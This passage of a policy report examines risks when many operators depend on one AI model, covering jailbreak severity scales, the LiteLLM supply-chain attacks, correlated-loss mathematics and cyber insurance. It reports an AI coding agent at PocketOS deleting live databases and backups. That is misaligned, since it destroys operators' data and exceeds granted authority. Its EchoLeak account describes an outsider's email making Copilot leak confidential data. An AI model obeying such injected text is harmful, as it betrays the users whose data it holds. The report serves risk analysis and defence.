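Some problems continued after July 1. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer for access. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the restored model restricted coding tasks more than before and declined basic biology questions.

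### How Anthropic proposes to rate jailbreaks

In June, neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
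2. *Breadth* is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
3. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

A fuller draft, which appears to be the latest version, followed within days. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it on July 3. Under this draft, Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on the four criteria to rate its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the rating, for example when no mitigation is available in the near term, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak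 is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can find. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, that bypass would also rate CJS-0, or close to it. The government might not have accepted this rating, but the two sides would at least have been arguing about whether other available tools can do the same, which outsiders can test. Anthropic has also committed to deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it has opened a channel for researchers to report their findings.

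None of the scale's four criteria measures how many operators run the model, so a jailbreak gets the same base score whether the model has ten operators or ten thousand. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, so a prompt injection that makes an assistant leak its operator's files does not fit it well.

CNAS had published a rival list of four criteria on June 26. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that keeps working through a long conversation or while the model carries out a task as an agent. CNAS also wants US agencies to assess jailbreaks through a standing process, whereas Anthropic's draft mainly guides the vendor's response.

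### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's own emails and files. Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot disclose this information without the worker clicking on anything. Copilot was reading the outsider's text while it had the worker's access to confidential material. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to reach privileged data. Their view is close to the design rule that David C relays for prompt injection in general.

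Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The public learned of it on June 11, 2025, when Microsoft filed CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The entry, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes the product as exclusively a hosted service and lists no version numbers, because customers had no copy to update. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users had nothing further to do.

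Microsoft had reserved the catalogue number on April 9, about two months before publication. It may have known of the flaw during that time without warning Copilot customers, although companies can also reserve numbers before they need them. Operators could have limited what Copilot was allowed to read, but without a warning they had no particular reason to.

Even the severity of a well-documented flaw is partly a matter of judgement. On the usual ten-point scale, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists a score of 7.5. Both scores reflect a serious threat to confidential data, but only Microsoft's includes the assumptions that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and that it could slightly alter data.

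EchoLeak seems to have done operators very little harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, though it classed the attack as one that could be automated. To find out whether anyone had taken their data, operators probably had to rely largely on Microsoft, which ran the service. CISA's assessment dates from June 2025 and cannot rule out an earlier attack that nobody noticed.

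The central repair worked well for this flaw, though Copilot's model may still confuse instructions with data. In 2026, the Microsoft Security Response Center published another advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, on an information-disclosure flaw in the same product, and again told customers they needed to do nothing.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use many vendors' models through one interface. An operator might adopt it to avoid depending on a single vendor, and then depend on LiteLLM instead. Programmers usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of free software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, with many of those installations made by automatic systems that rebuild a company's software several times a day.

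On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The malware searched a machine for passwords, access keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. The flaw was in the software around the model rather than the model itself, so no model vendor could have repaired it.

The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its code for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and so ran a copy that attackers had altered. That copy could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish new releases, because every step of the build shared one environment. LiteLLM's users were then exposed in the same way.

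FutureSearch, which described the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), sent PyPI the first report. Twelve more reports from users followed. FutureSearch noted that hundreds of bots had flooded the public discussion of the problem and that LiteLLM's owner account had closed it, probably because the attackers controlled that account. The next day, Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, passed the formal advisory to a mailing list for open-source security.

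Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays an analysis that found 46,996 in 46 minutes. These counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the sources disagree mainly about how long the attack lasted. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. Neither count measures the number of victims, because one company's systems can download a package many times.

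Whether an operator was hit depended largely on whether it had already *pinned* its software, that is, set it to install only a chosen version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version. In Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, one affected company reports that its pinned projects were completely protected and its unpinned ones were vulnerable. Some operators may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because it can be installed through other packages. Willison relays an analysis that found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which did not pin it in a way that would have avoided the malware.

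PyPI could block further downloads, and LiteLLM released a clean version on March 30, but neither step could undo the theft. Datadog Security Labs advised operators to assume that every credential on a machine that had installed a malicious version had been stolen. Each affected operator therefore had to work out for itself which of its systems had installed the package, search them for remaining malware and replace its passwords and keys.

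Automatic updates can protect or harm operators, as EchoLeak and LiteLLM show. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak reached every customer at once because customers had no say in which version they ran. With LiteLLM, the operators that always installed the newest version got the malware. PyPI now recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. Clients of a hosted model can delay updates in a similar way only if the vendor lets them stay on an older version.

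LiteLLM also shows how hard it is to prevent a repeat. After March, the project separated the steps of its build system and began to sign some of its releases so that users could check where they came from. Attackers struck again on October 21, 2026, when the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A user who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid. The malware also reached LiteLLM's ready-made container images, whose users had escaped the March attack.

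### How common are such incidents?

Three cases are too few to show how often attackers exploit shared flaws, and they are a poor sample because each became public for a reason that many flaws lack. Amazon's finding led to a government order. Aim and Microsoft chose to publicise EchoLeak. The LiteLLM malware ran on users' machines, where the users could find and examine it.

An exploit against a hosted model leaves most of its traces in the vendor's and operator's records, and either may overlook them or prefer to keep quiet. A vendor can also fix a hosted model without its customers noticing, so nobody outside the vendors can count the flaws fixed this way. Serious weaknesses are not rare, at least for skilled testers. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

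Only one of the three cases had confirmed attacks, and its flaw was in ordinary software. The other two involved a model's learned behaviour, and neither has a publicly confirmed victim. Those two cases are therefore no basis for estimating what operators would lose if attackers used one behavioural flaw against many of them at once.

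## When is one shared model riskier than several, and will insurers cover it?

Data on shared losses is missing, so this example is invented. Suppose 100 operators use one vendor's model, and each has a 10 per cent chance every year of losing $1 million through a flaw in it. Their combined expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. That average is the same whether the operators lose money separately or all together, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

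Bad years are much worse when one exploit can hit every operator. If losses are independent, between 4 and 16 operators have a loss in most years, and the chance that the total exceeds $20 million is below 0.1 per cent. If a single exploit hits either everyone or no one, the operators lose nothing in nine years out of ten and $100 million in the other.

### How correlation changes the total

Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because some flaws affect only one operator and permissions and filters will save some operators from the flaws that they share. The usual measure of how far a yearly total strays from its average is the standard deviation, which in this example is

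√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

in millions of dollars. *N* is the number of operators (100), *p* is each operator's yearly chance of a loss (0.1), and *ρ* is the correlation between the losses of any two operators. The part *Np*(1 − *p*) is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the total would have if the losses were independent. The last bracket multiplies it, because each operator has *N* − 1 others that it may fail with.

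| Correlation *ρ* | If one operator has a loss, the chance that another given operator has one too | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $3 million |
| 0.1 | 19% | $9.9 million |
| 1 | 100% | $30 million |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation and removes most of the benefit of pooling many operators' risks. With 10,000 operators, the expected loss is $1 billion. The standard deviation is $30 million if the losses are independent, but about $949 million if the correlation is 0.1.

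*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a fleet of AI agents built on one foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve System staff but write in their own names. They show that adding more agents cannot push the average loss in the worst years, relative to the size of the fleet, below a certain floor. In their model, differences between agents can stop an exploit from spreading, but only preventing the common failure or reducing the dependence on one model lowers the floor. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. The floor follows from the assumption that a common shock exists, so the practical question is how large that shock would be.

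The standard deviation alone doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that in about one year in 91 a shock causes losses at all 100 operators, while in other years each has an independent 9 per cent chance of a loss. It could also mean that in one year in ten each operator has a 38 per cent chance of a loss, compared with 7 per cent in the other nine. Both cases have the same expected loss and standard deviation, but the chance of losing more than $20 million is about 1 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second, and only the first has any real chance of a $100 million loss. An insurer would need to know which case it faced, and nobody has yet measured even the correlation for losses through flaws in AI models.

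### Dividing the operators among several models

Now suppose the 100 operators divide equally among several models with nothing in common. Each model still has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a flaw that costs its users $1 million each.

| Models in use | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing over $20 million | Chance that all 100 operators lose | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | $30 million |
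| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% | $21.2 million |
| 5 | 41% | 8.1% | 0.001% | $13.4 million |
| 10 | 65% | 7.0% | practically nil | $9.5 million |

A second model cuts the chance of total loss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing more than $20 million, since a flaw in either model now costs $50 million. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how large a loss the operators, or society, can bear. If $50 million would be a catastrophe, two models are worse than one. Even with ten models, there is a 7 per cent chance of losing more than $20 million, because the ten users of each model still fail together. Real models also share weaknesses, so changing vendors protects less than the table suggests.

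The table also assumes that one shared model is as likely to fail as each of several, but it may be less likely. If a thorough security test costs $1 million, 100 operators of one model can share it for $10,000 each, whereas the same money spread over ten models pays for only a tenth as much testing of each. A vendor can also repair a hosted model for every operator at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If this testing and repair halved the yearly chance of a flaw to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, which is lower than dividing the operators among any number of unimproved models could achieve. But the chance that all 100 operators lose would still be five times as high as with two unimproved models.

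Someone who thinks a $100 million loss is ten times as bad as a $10 million loss should prefer the better-guarded shared model. The case for using several models depends on losses doing more damage when they happen at the same time. This seems plausible for banks, whose customers could not turn to a rival if every bank's assistant failed on the same day, and for any industry whose firms would compete for the same few specialists to clean up. It is less plausible for a hundred unrelated shops that each lose some customer records.

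Running several models also means more work for the individual operator, which has to test each one, adapt its instructions and connectors, and review its contracts again. The benefit depends on how it uses them. If it sends half of its customers to each of two unrelated models, a flaw in either can hurt it, and its yearly chance of some loss rises from 10 to 19 per cent. If it keeps the second model only as a backup, the chance of an attack stays at 10 per cent, but the operator can switch when the first fails. If both models must approve a refund before the money moves, an attacker has to fool both, but the operator pays to run two models on every refund.

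Offering several independent models may also require more data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. This is straightforward with a separate dataset for each model, because the models' errors are then independent. With a single dataset, retraining may produce a model that avoids an error caused by random choices during training, but if the data contain no examples of a certain kind of case, every model trained on them has the same gap. For the hardest cases, Cohen and colleagues prove that each further tenfold cut in the chance of joint failure needs at least a fixed extra amount of data. Their results concern ordinary errors by systems that sort cases into two groups, but a vendor that wanted to offer two independent models might have a similar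 problem.

### Can a better shared model leave its users worse off?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that operators choosing for themselves can all pick the same model even when that isn't the best arrangement overall, and that this can happen without an attack or any other unusual event.

In one thought experiment, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

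In an invented example of what can go wrong, two firms choose among three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking has a 40 per cent chance of being the true order and is otherwise random. The algorithm's ranking has a 43 per cent chance of being the true order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
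|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 61.0 | 60.6 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 62.2 | 60.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 60.8, when they could have had 61.0 by both ignoring it. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If it uses the same ranking as the first, it gets the second-ranked candidate, who is worth 50 on average. If both firms rank for themselves, the second firm sometimes spots a good candidate the first missed, so its hire is worth 52 on average. The algorithm's small advantage in accuracy doesn't make up for losing the second opinion.

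Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate two firms' own rankings of job candidates are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. A much more accurate algorithm would benefit both. The proof covers a broad class of rankings that meets two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate a ranking puts first must still be better on average than the one it puts second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

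The loss in the invented example is tiny, and a later result limits how large it can get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) use a more general version of the model to prove that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement (this is Robert Kleinberg, whereas the 2021 paper is by Jon). They call this "close to optimal", but in the worst case an industry would lose half the value of its hiring, which few industries would consider minor.

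Both results depend on firms competing for something only one of them can have. The bank and the airline don't compete this way when their assistants answer customers, so the paradox doesn't apply directly to shared vulnerabilities. Still, it shows that widespread adoption is poor evidence that a shared model serves its users well as a group.

### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough reply to monoculture's critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three groups of objections, mostly as they apply to hiring, and conclude that none is decisive.

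The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so the same number of people end up without a job either way. With three candidates and two firms, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and, if each firm has its own ranking, in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is one in three in both cases.

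This reply does not apply to exploits. Hedden and Raghavan note that every film festival can give its best-actor award to the same person, and they accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people in that case. Exploits are more like film awards than hiring, because stealing from one operator does not stop an attacker from stealing from the other 99.

Another objection is that if everyone uses one algorithm, applicants have a single target and gain more by learning to fool it than by becoming better candidates. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared system can itself combine many algorithms, such as by averaging their scores, which makes it harder to fool. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of many independent estimates was best at selecting candidates, separate estimates came close behind, and one ordinary shared estimate did worst. But the errors in these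 simulations were independent, which they concede is unrealistic. An attacker would also look for a method that fools most of the component models at once, and someone has to pay to build and run them all.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a shared system is that it explores less, a point other critics have barely raised. If everyone relies on the same early evidence, an unlucky early result can make them all abandon the best option, whereas separate groups are more likely to give it another chance. Something similar might happen in defence. Ten vendors with ten approaches to prompt injection could reveal which approach works, while one dominant vendor might stop at the first that seems adequate. But a large vendor can also run its own experiments, a point Hedden and Raghavan make about companies such as Google and Netflix.

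Hedden and Raghavan mention computer security only as an analogy in a footnote, so their defence of shared systems largely leaves out the common shock, in which one flaw harms many users at once. Their more useful point here is that a fair comparison is between a carefully built shared system and the separate systems that would actually replace it.

### Why correlated losses worry insurers

Insurance works because most customers don't claim in the same year. Suppose the 100 operators each pay $200,000 into a fund, for a total of $20 million. If their losses are independent, the fund can pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000, and it usually has about $10 million left over. If their losses always happen together, the fund fails one year in ten, when it owes $100 million and can pay each operator only 20 cents on the dollar.

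To pay in full, the fund would need $1 million from each operator. But an operator with $1 million to spare could keep it in the bank, so pooling would achieve nothing. The fund could save up over years without a shock, but it would need five yearly payments to reach $100 million, and there is a 34 per cent chance that the shock comes before the fifth. Outside investors could promise the missing $80 million, but with a 10 per cent chance of losing it they would want at least $8 million a year, plus a profit. A large insurer that also covers storms and car accidents could absorb a $100 million loss, but would face the same problem with a larger shock.

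Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished between correlated failures within a firm and across firms. A firm has more reason to buy cover when its own systems tend to fail together, but an insurer has to charge more when many firms fail together. Insider attacks are therefore good candidates for insurance, because a dishonest employee might damage much of one company without affecting any other. Worms are harder to insure because they can hit many firms at once; Mydoom infected an estimated one million computers within five days.

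By this reasoning, a bank can insure against giving its assistant too many permissions, since other banks will make different mistakes. A flaw in the model itself is like a worm because it may cause all the bank's products that use the model to fail together, along with those of the insurer's other clients. Insurers find this risk the hardest to cover, although it is the one the bank most wants covered.

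Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage gap*. In the version of his remark given by Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), they could not absorb 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. At $1 million each, those claims would total $10 billion.

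Insurers may also be among the operators that fail. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, reviews how insurers could use general-purpose models to read claims and set prices, and warns that reusing the same models would make them dependent on shared predictions and providers. An insurer's claims system could then fail on the day its clients needed it.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

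An insurer can offer partial cover. The table shows what different terms would mean for the 100 operators in a year when each loses $1 million.

| Terms | Each insured operator receives | The insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $1 million | $100 million |
| A limit of $500,000 on each AI claim | $500,000 | $50 million |
| A limit of $20 million on any single event | $200,000 | $20 million |
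| Full cover, but for only 20 of the 100 | $1 million | $20 million |
| No cover for events that hit many customers | Nothing | Nothing |

The public argument began with insurers' attempts to exclude AI from coverage altogether. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that large insurers had asked US state regulators for permission to do this. AI Central names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could affect almost any company whose products include AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, so the requests are better evidence of what insurers wanted to be able to exclude than of what coverage their customers lost.

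Standard exclusions for generative AI followed in January 2026. Most US insurers rely on policy wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists three new ISO forms for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Form CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the advertising and personal injury claims, such as defamation by a chatbot, and CG 35 08 applies to liability for products and completed work. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) stresses that the generative AI exclusion is optional and that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies.

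In July, trade journalist Jergler (2026) also reported, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. Rosanes (2026) then reported, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and "errors and omissions" policies, which cover mistakes in professional services. Neither Jergler nor Lucas shows what share of policies now has an exclusion.

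These exclusions matter less for shared vulnerabilities than the headlines suggest, because if an attacker used a prompt injection to steal money or data from the bank, it would normally claim on its cyber policy. Instead of excluding AI, leading cyber insurers now add clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Jones Day notes that some insurers also market separate AI policies, but *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought one.

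The new cyber clauses can limit or exclude AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with a $5 million limit that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also reports that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. A policy with that exclusion would never pay the 100 operators who always lose together, even if it appeared to cover AI failures in full.

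Another gap concerns what counts as an attack. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted its live databases and backups in nine seconds, using a valid access key with too many permissions. A cyber policy that requires an unauthorised intruder might not cover this loss, because no one broke in. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a bank's AI assistant move money, the assistant still uses the bank's own credentials. Unless the policy addresses this case, the bank and its insurer could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a break-in.

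### Can insurers enforce good practice?

AI Central suggests that the insurance industry could regulate AI faster than any government. People had similar hopes for cyber insurance two decades ago. Böhme and Kataria wrote in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006) that lower premiums were expected to reward firms for better security, and that insurers were expected to collect and share information about incidents. But they doubted that the market could grow easily, because of the same correlation problem.

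Insurers can use premium discounts to encourage operators to reduce their risk. Suppose a filter costs one of the 100 operators $50,000 a year and cuts its chance of a $1 million loss from 10 to 4 per cent. The filter saves $60,000 in expected losses, so an uninsured operator should buy it. If the operator has full cover at a fixed premium, the insurer gets the saving and the operator has no financial reason to buy the filter. The insurer can restore the incentive by taking, say, $55,000 off the premium of any operator that installs it. The operator and the insurer then each gain $5,000, provided the insurer can check that the filter is installed and switched on.

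*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* observes that insured firms may take more risks because insurers cannot always see what they do, and that earlier studies reached mixed conclusions about how cyber insurance affects firms' behaviour. To check an AI system, the insurer would need to inspect permissions, connectors and instructions that an operator may change every week.

Insurers must also know which precautions work, and for ordinary cyber risk they have some idea. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimates that prompt patching, divided networks and reliable backups can reduce losses in extreme events by up to 57 per cent. It estimates that insuring more varied customers, including in the technology they use, can reduce those losses by up to 42 per cent. Both figures are the best results from a simulation, not records of actual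 claims.

Standard measures may do less against failures of AI. Kenneally told Hinton that they had not helped in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her new company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in showing that these measures fall short, and the figure depends heavily on which incidents one counts. But it fits what is known about behavioural flaws. Operators cannot patch a hosted model, and a backup does not recover leaked customer data. The measures that should help most, such as narrow permissions, are specific to each assistant and hard to cover in a standard questionnaire.

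An insurer that excludes common shocks also has no reason to offer a discount to operators that prepare for them, because the preparation saves it nothing. The operator then bears the whole loss and ought to take more care, but only if it knows it isn't covered. Kenneally complains that many companies have lost cover for AI without noticing, which leaves them uninsured and with no added incentive to take care.

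An operator's insurer has even less influence over the flaw at its source, because it has no contract with the vendor. It could charge customers of a badly defended model more, or refuse to cover them, and a vendor might respond if enough insurers did the same. It could also raise the premium when many of its other clients already use the applicant's model. The applicant would then pay something for adding to the concentration, which nobody currently charges for. Insurers would first need to know which models their clients depend on, including models hidden inside other companies' products, and be able to compare how secure those models are.

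## Who has reason to pay for defence when many depend on one model?

Insurance spreads losses, but somebody still has to pay to remove the flaw that causes them. Each of the 100 operators in the running example has a 10 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million. Suppose the vendor could cut that chance to 2 per cent by retraining and retesting the model for $2 million a year. Together the operators would save $8 million a year on average, four times what the fix costs, but each would save only $80,000, so none of them will buy it alone. The vendor loses no money when someone robs an operator, so it gains nothing from the fix either.

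An operator that paid for the whole fix would get 1 per cent of the benefit. The rest is an *externality*, a cost or benefit to others that a party ignores when making a choice. Operators that got the fix without paying would be *free-riding*.

The vendor may have more reason to act than this suggests. If customers could see that its model had become safer, it could charge each of them $50,000 more, collect $5 million for a $2 million fix and still leave every operator $30,000 better off. But this is hard to show, since no test can prove that a weakness is gone. Operators have little reason to pay extra for a fix if they can't tell whether it is thorough or just well advertised.

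### When will the operators pay together?

Suppose the vendor offers to make the fix only if all 100 operators pay $20,000 each. If the other 99 have paid, the last operator can spend $20,000 to save $80,000, so it pays too. If it expects even one of the others to refuse, its $20,000 would buy nothing, so it keeps the money. "Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Each operator is $60,000 better off when everyone pays than when nobody does.

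The plan needs every operator to pay, so each must place a lot of trust in the others. If the vendor keeps the money when the plan fails, an operator should pay only if it sees more than a 1 in 4 chance that all the others will. If the others decide independently, each of them has to be about 98.6 per cent likely to pay. A refund if the plan fails solves most of this problem, because operators then risk nothing by paying. Collecting the pledges publicly, one after another, also helps. The last operator knows that its pledge decides whether the plan goes ahead, so it has reason to pledge. The operator before it can foresee this, and so on back to the first.

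The all-or-nothing rule prevents free-riding, but it also gives every operator a veto, and one of the 100 may be unable or unwilling to pay. The vendor could instead ask 40 operators for $50,000 each. Each of the 40 would gain $30,000 and would know that the fix depended on its payment, so it would have no reason to drop out. But the other 60 would each gain $80,000 without paying, and every operator would rather be one of them. The group therefore has to agree on who pays as well as whether to pay. At least 26 operators must pay for each payer to come out ahead, because with only 25, each would pay $80,000, which is all it saves from the fix.

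### What if each operator can protect itself?

Suppose an operator can also buy a local safeguard, such as a filter with narrower permissions, that costs $30,000 a year and halves the operator's own risk. The safeguard is worth buying before the fix, when it saves $50,000 in expected losses, but not afterwards, when it saves only $10,000.

| Measures taken | Cost of the measures | Expected losses | Total |
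|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Safeguards alone | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Fix alone | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Both | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |

Operators that decide separately buy only safeguards, and together they spend twice what the fix would cost. Each is choosing sensibly, because the safeguard is the best thing an operator can buy without the fix. But the option of buying a safeguard makes a joint purchase of the fix harder. An operator that can protect itself gains only $40,000 from the agreed fix instead of $60,000, so it needs to see at least a 1 in 3 chance that all the others will pay, up from 1 in 4.

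The outcome can be even worse if the operators expect the vendor to act. An operator that puts the probability of a fix at *s* expects its safeguard to save $50,000 − $40,000 × *s*, which is less than the price once *s* exceeds one half. If all 100 operators think the fix more likely than not, none of them buys a safeguard, and if the vendor then does nothing, they pay the full $10 million. The vendor can make a similar calculation about the operators. Once they all have safeguards, the fix saves only another $4 million. That is still more than the fix costs, but the vendor has less reason to spend the money.

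The fix looks good here partly because it has no side effects, unlike Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. If the $2 million fix made the model less useful, and that loss cost each operator more than $40,000 a year, safeguards alone would be cheaper.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether parties free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates three cases with a walled city. In the *total effort* case, defence depends on the builders' combined work on one wall. In the *weakest link* case, it depends on the wall's lowest stretch. In the *best shot* case, there are several walls and defence depends only on the highest.

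In his model, party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ that costs it *c*ᵢ per unit, and the system's reliability brings it a value *v*ᵢ. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts.

In the total-effort case, each party wants the sum of efforts to rise until one more unit would bring it less than the unit costs. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest sum. Once it has supplied that sum, the others have no reason to add to it, so they free-ride. The total is always less than would be best for the group. Another party might also have been able to do the work for less. For example, a bank with a great deal to lose might pay for testing that the vendor could have done at half the price. The same results hold in the best-shot case.

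Suppose, in a separate example, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost each operator $1 million, and that each $10,000 round of testing halves the remaining chance. An operator that considers only its own losses will buy three rounds, because a fourth would save it just $6,250. Counting everyone's losses, nine rounds are worth buying for 100 operators and 13 for 1,000, but an operator considering only its own losses still stops at three. This is Varian's result for identical parties, in which a growing group should supply more effort but still supplies the same amount.

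In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party. It is an equilibrium for all parties to make the same effort, at any level up to the one the least motivated party would choose for itself. If the parties are identical, the best of these equilibria is also best for the group, however many parties there are. Real parties differ, and a new party may find effort harder than all the others do. Varian therefore expects weakest-link systems to become less reliable as they grow. He expects total-effort systems to become more reliable, since a new party may instead find effort unusually easy.

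Testing a shared model is closest to total effort. Finding a flaw is equally useful whoever does it, and tests by the vendor, a bank and an outside researcher add up as long as they don't all try the same attacks. Writing the repair is more like a best shot, because the vendor will deploy only one. Local safeguards fit none of the three cases when the operators are unconnected. Narrower permissions at the bank don't protect the airline, so the bank gets the whole benefit and has good reason to pay (leaving aside attackers who pick another target when they find one well defended). But if the airline's assistant can send refund requests to the bank's assistant, and the bank's assistant trusts them, the pair becomes a weakest-link system, because an attacker has to fool only the less careful of the two.

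Reliability also depends on the order in which the parties act. Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, acting in turn leads to the best equilibrium, because whoever goes first knows that the next party will match a reasonable effort. When reliability depends on total effort, acting in turn never raises it and may lower it, because the party with the most at stake can move first, do nothing, and leave the work to someone who will do less of it. A legal standard of care could also guide a weakest-link group to the best equilibrium, because everyone would know what level of care to expect from the others.

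### Why protect yourself if your partner doesn't?

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studied connected parties in more detail, starting with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags that passengers check in with it, but at the time almost no airline screened bags transferred from others. In December 1988, terrorists checked in a bomb in Malta. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103 (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004, *Interdependent Security*). Staff at both airports assumed that someone had inspected it at the start.

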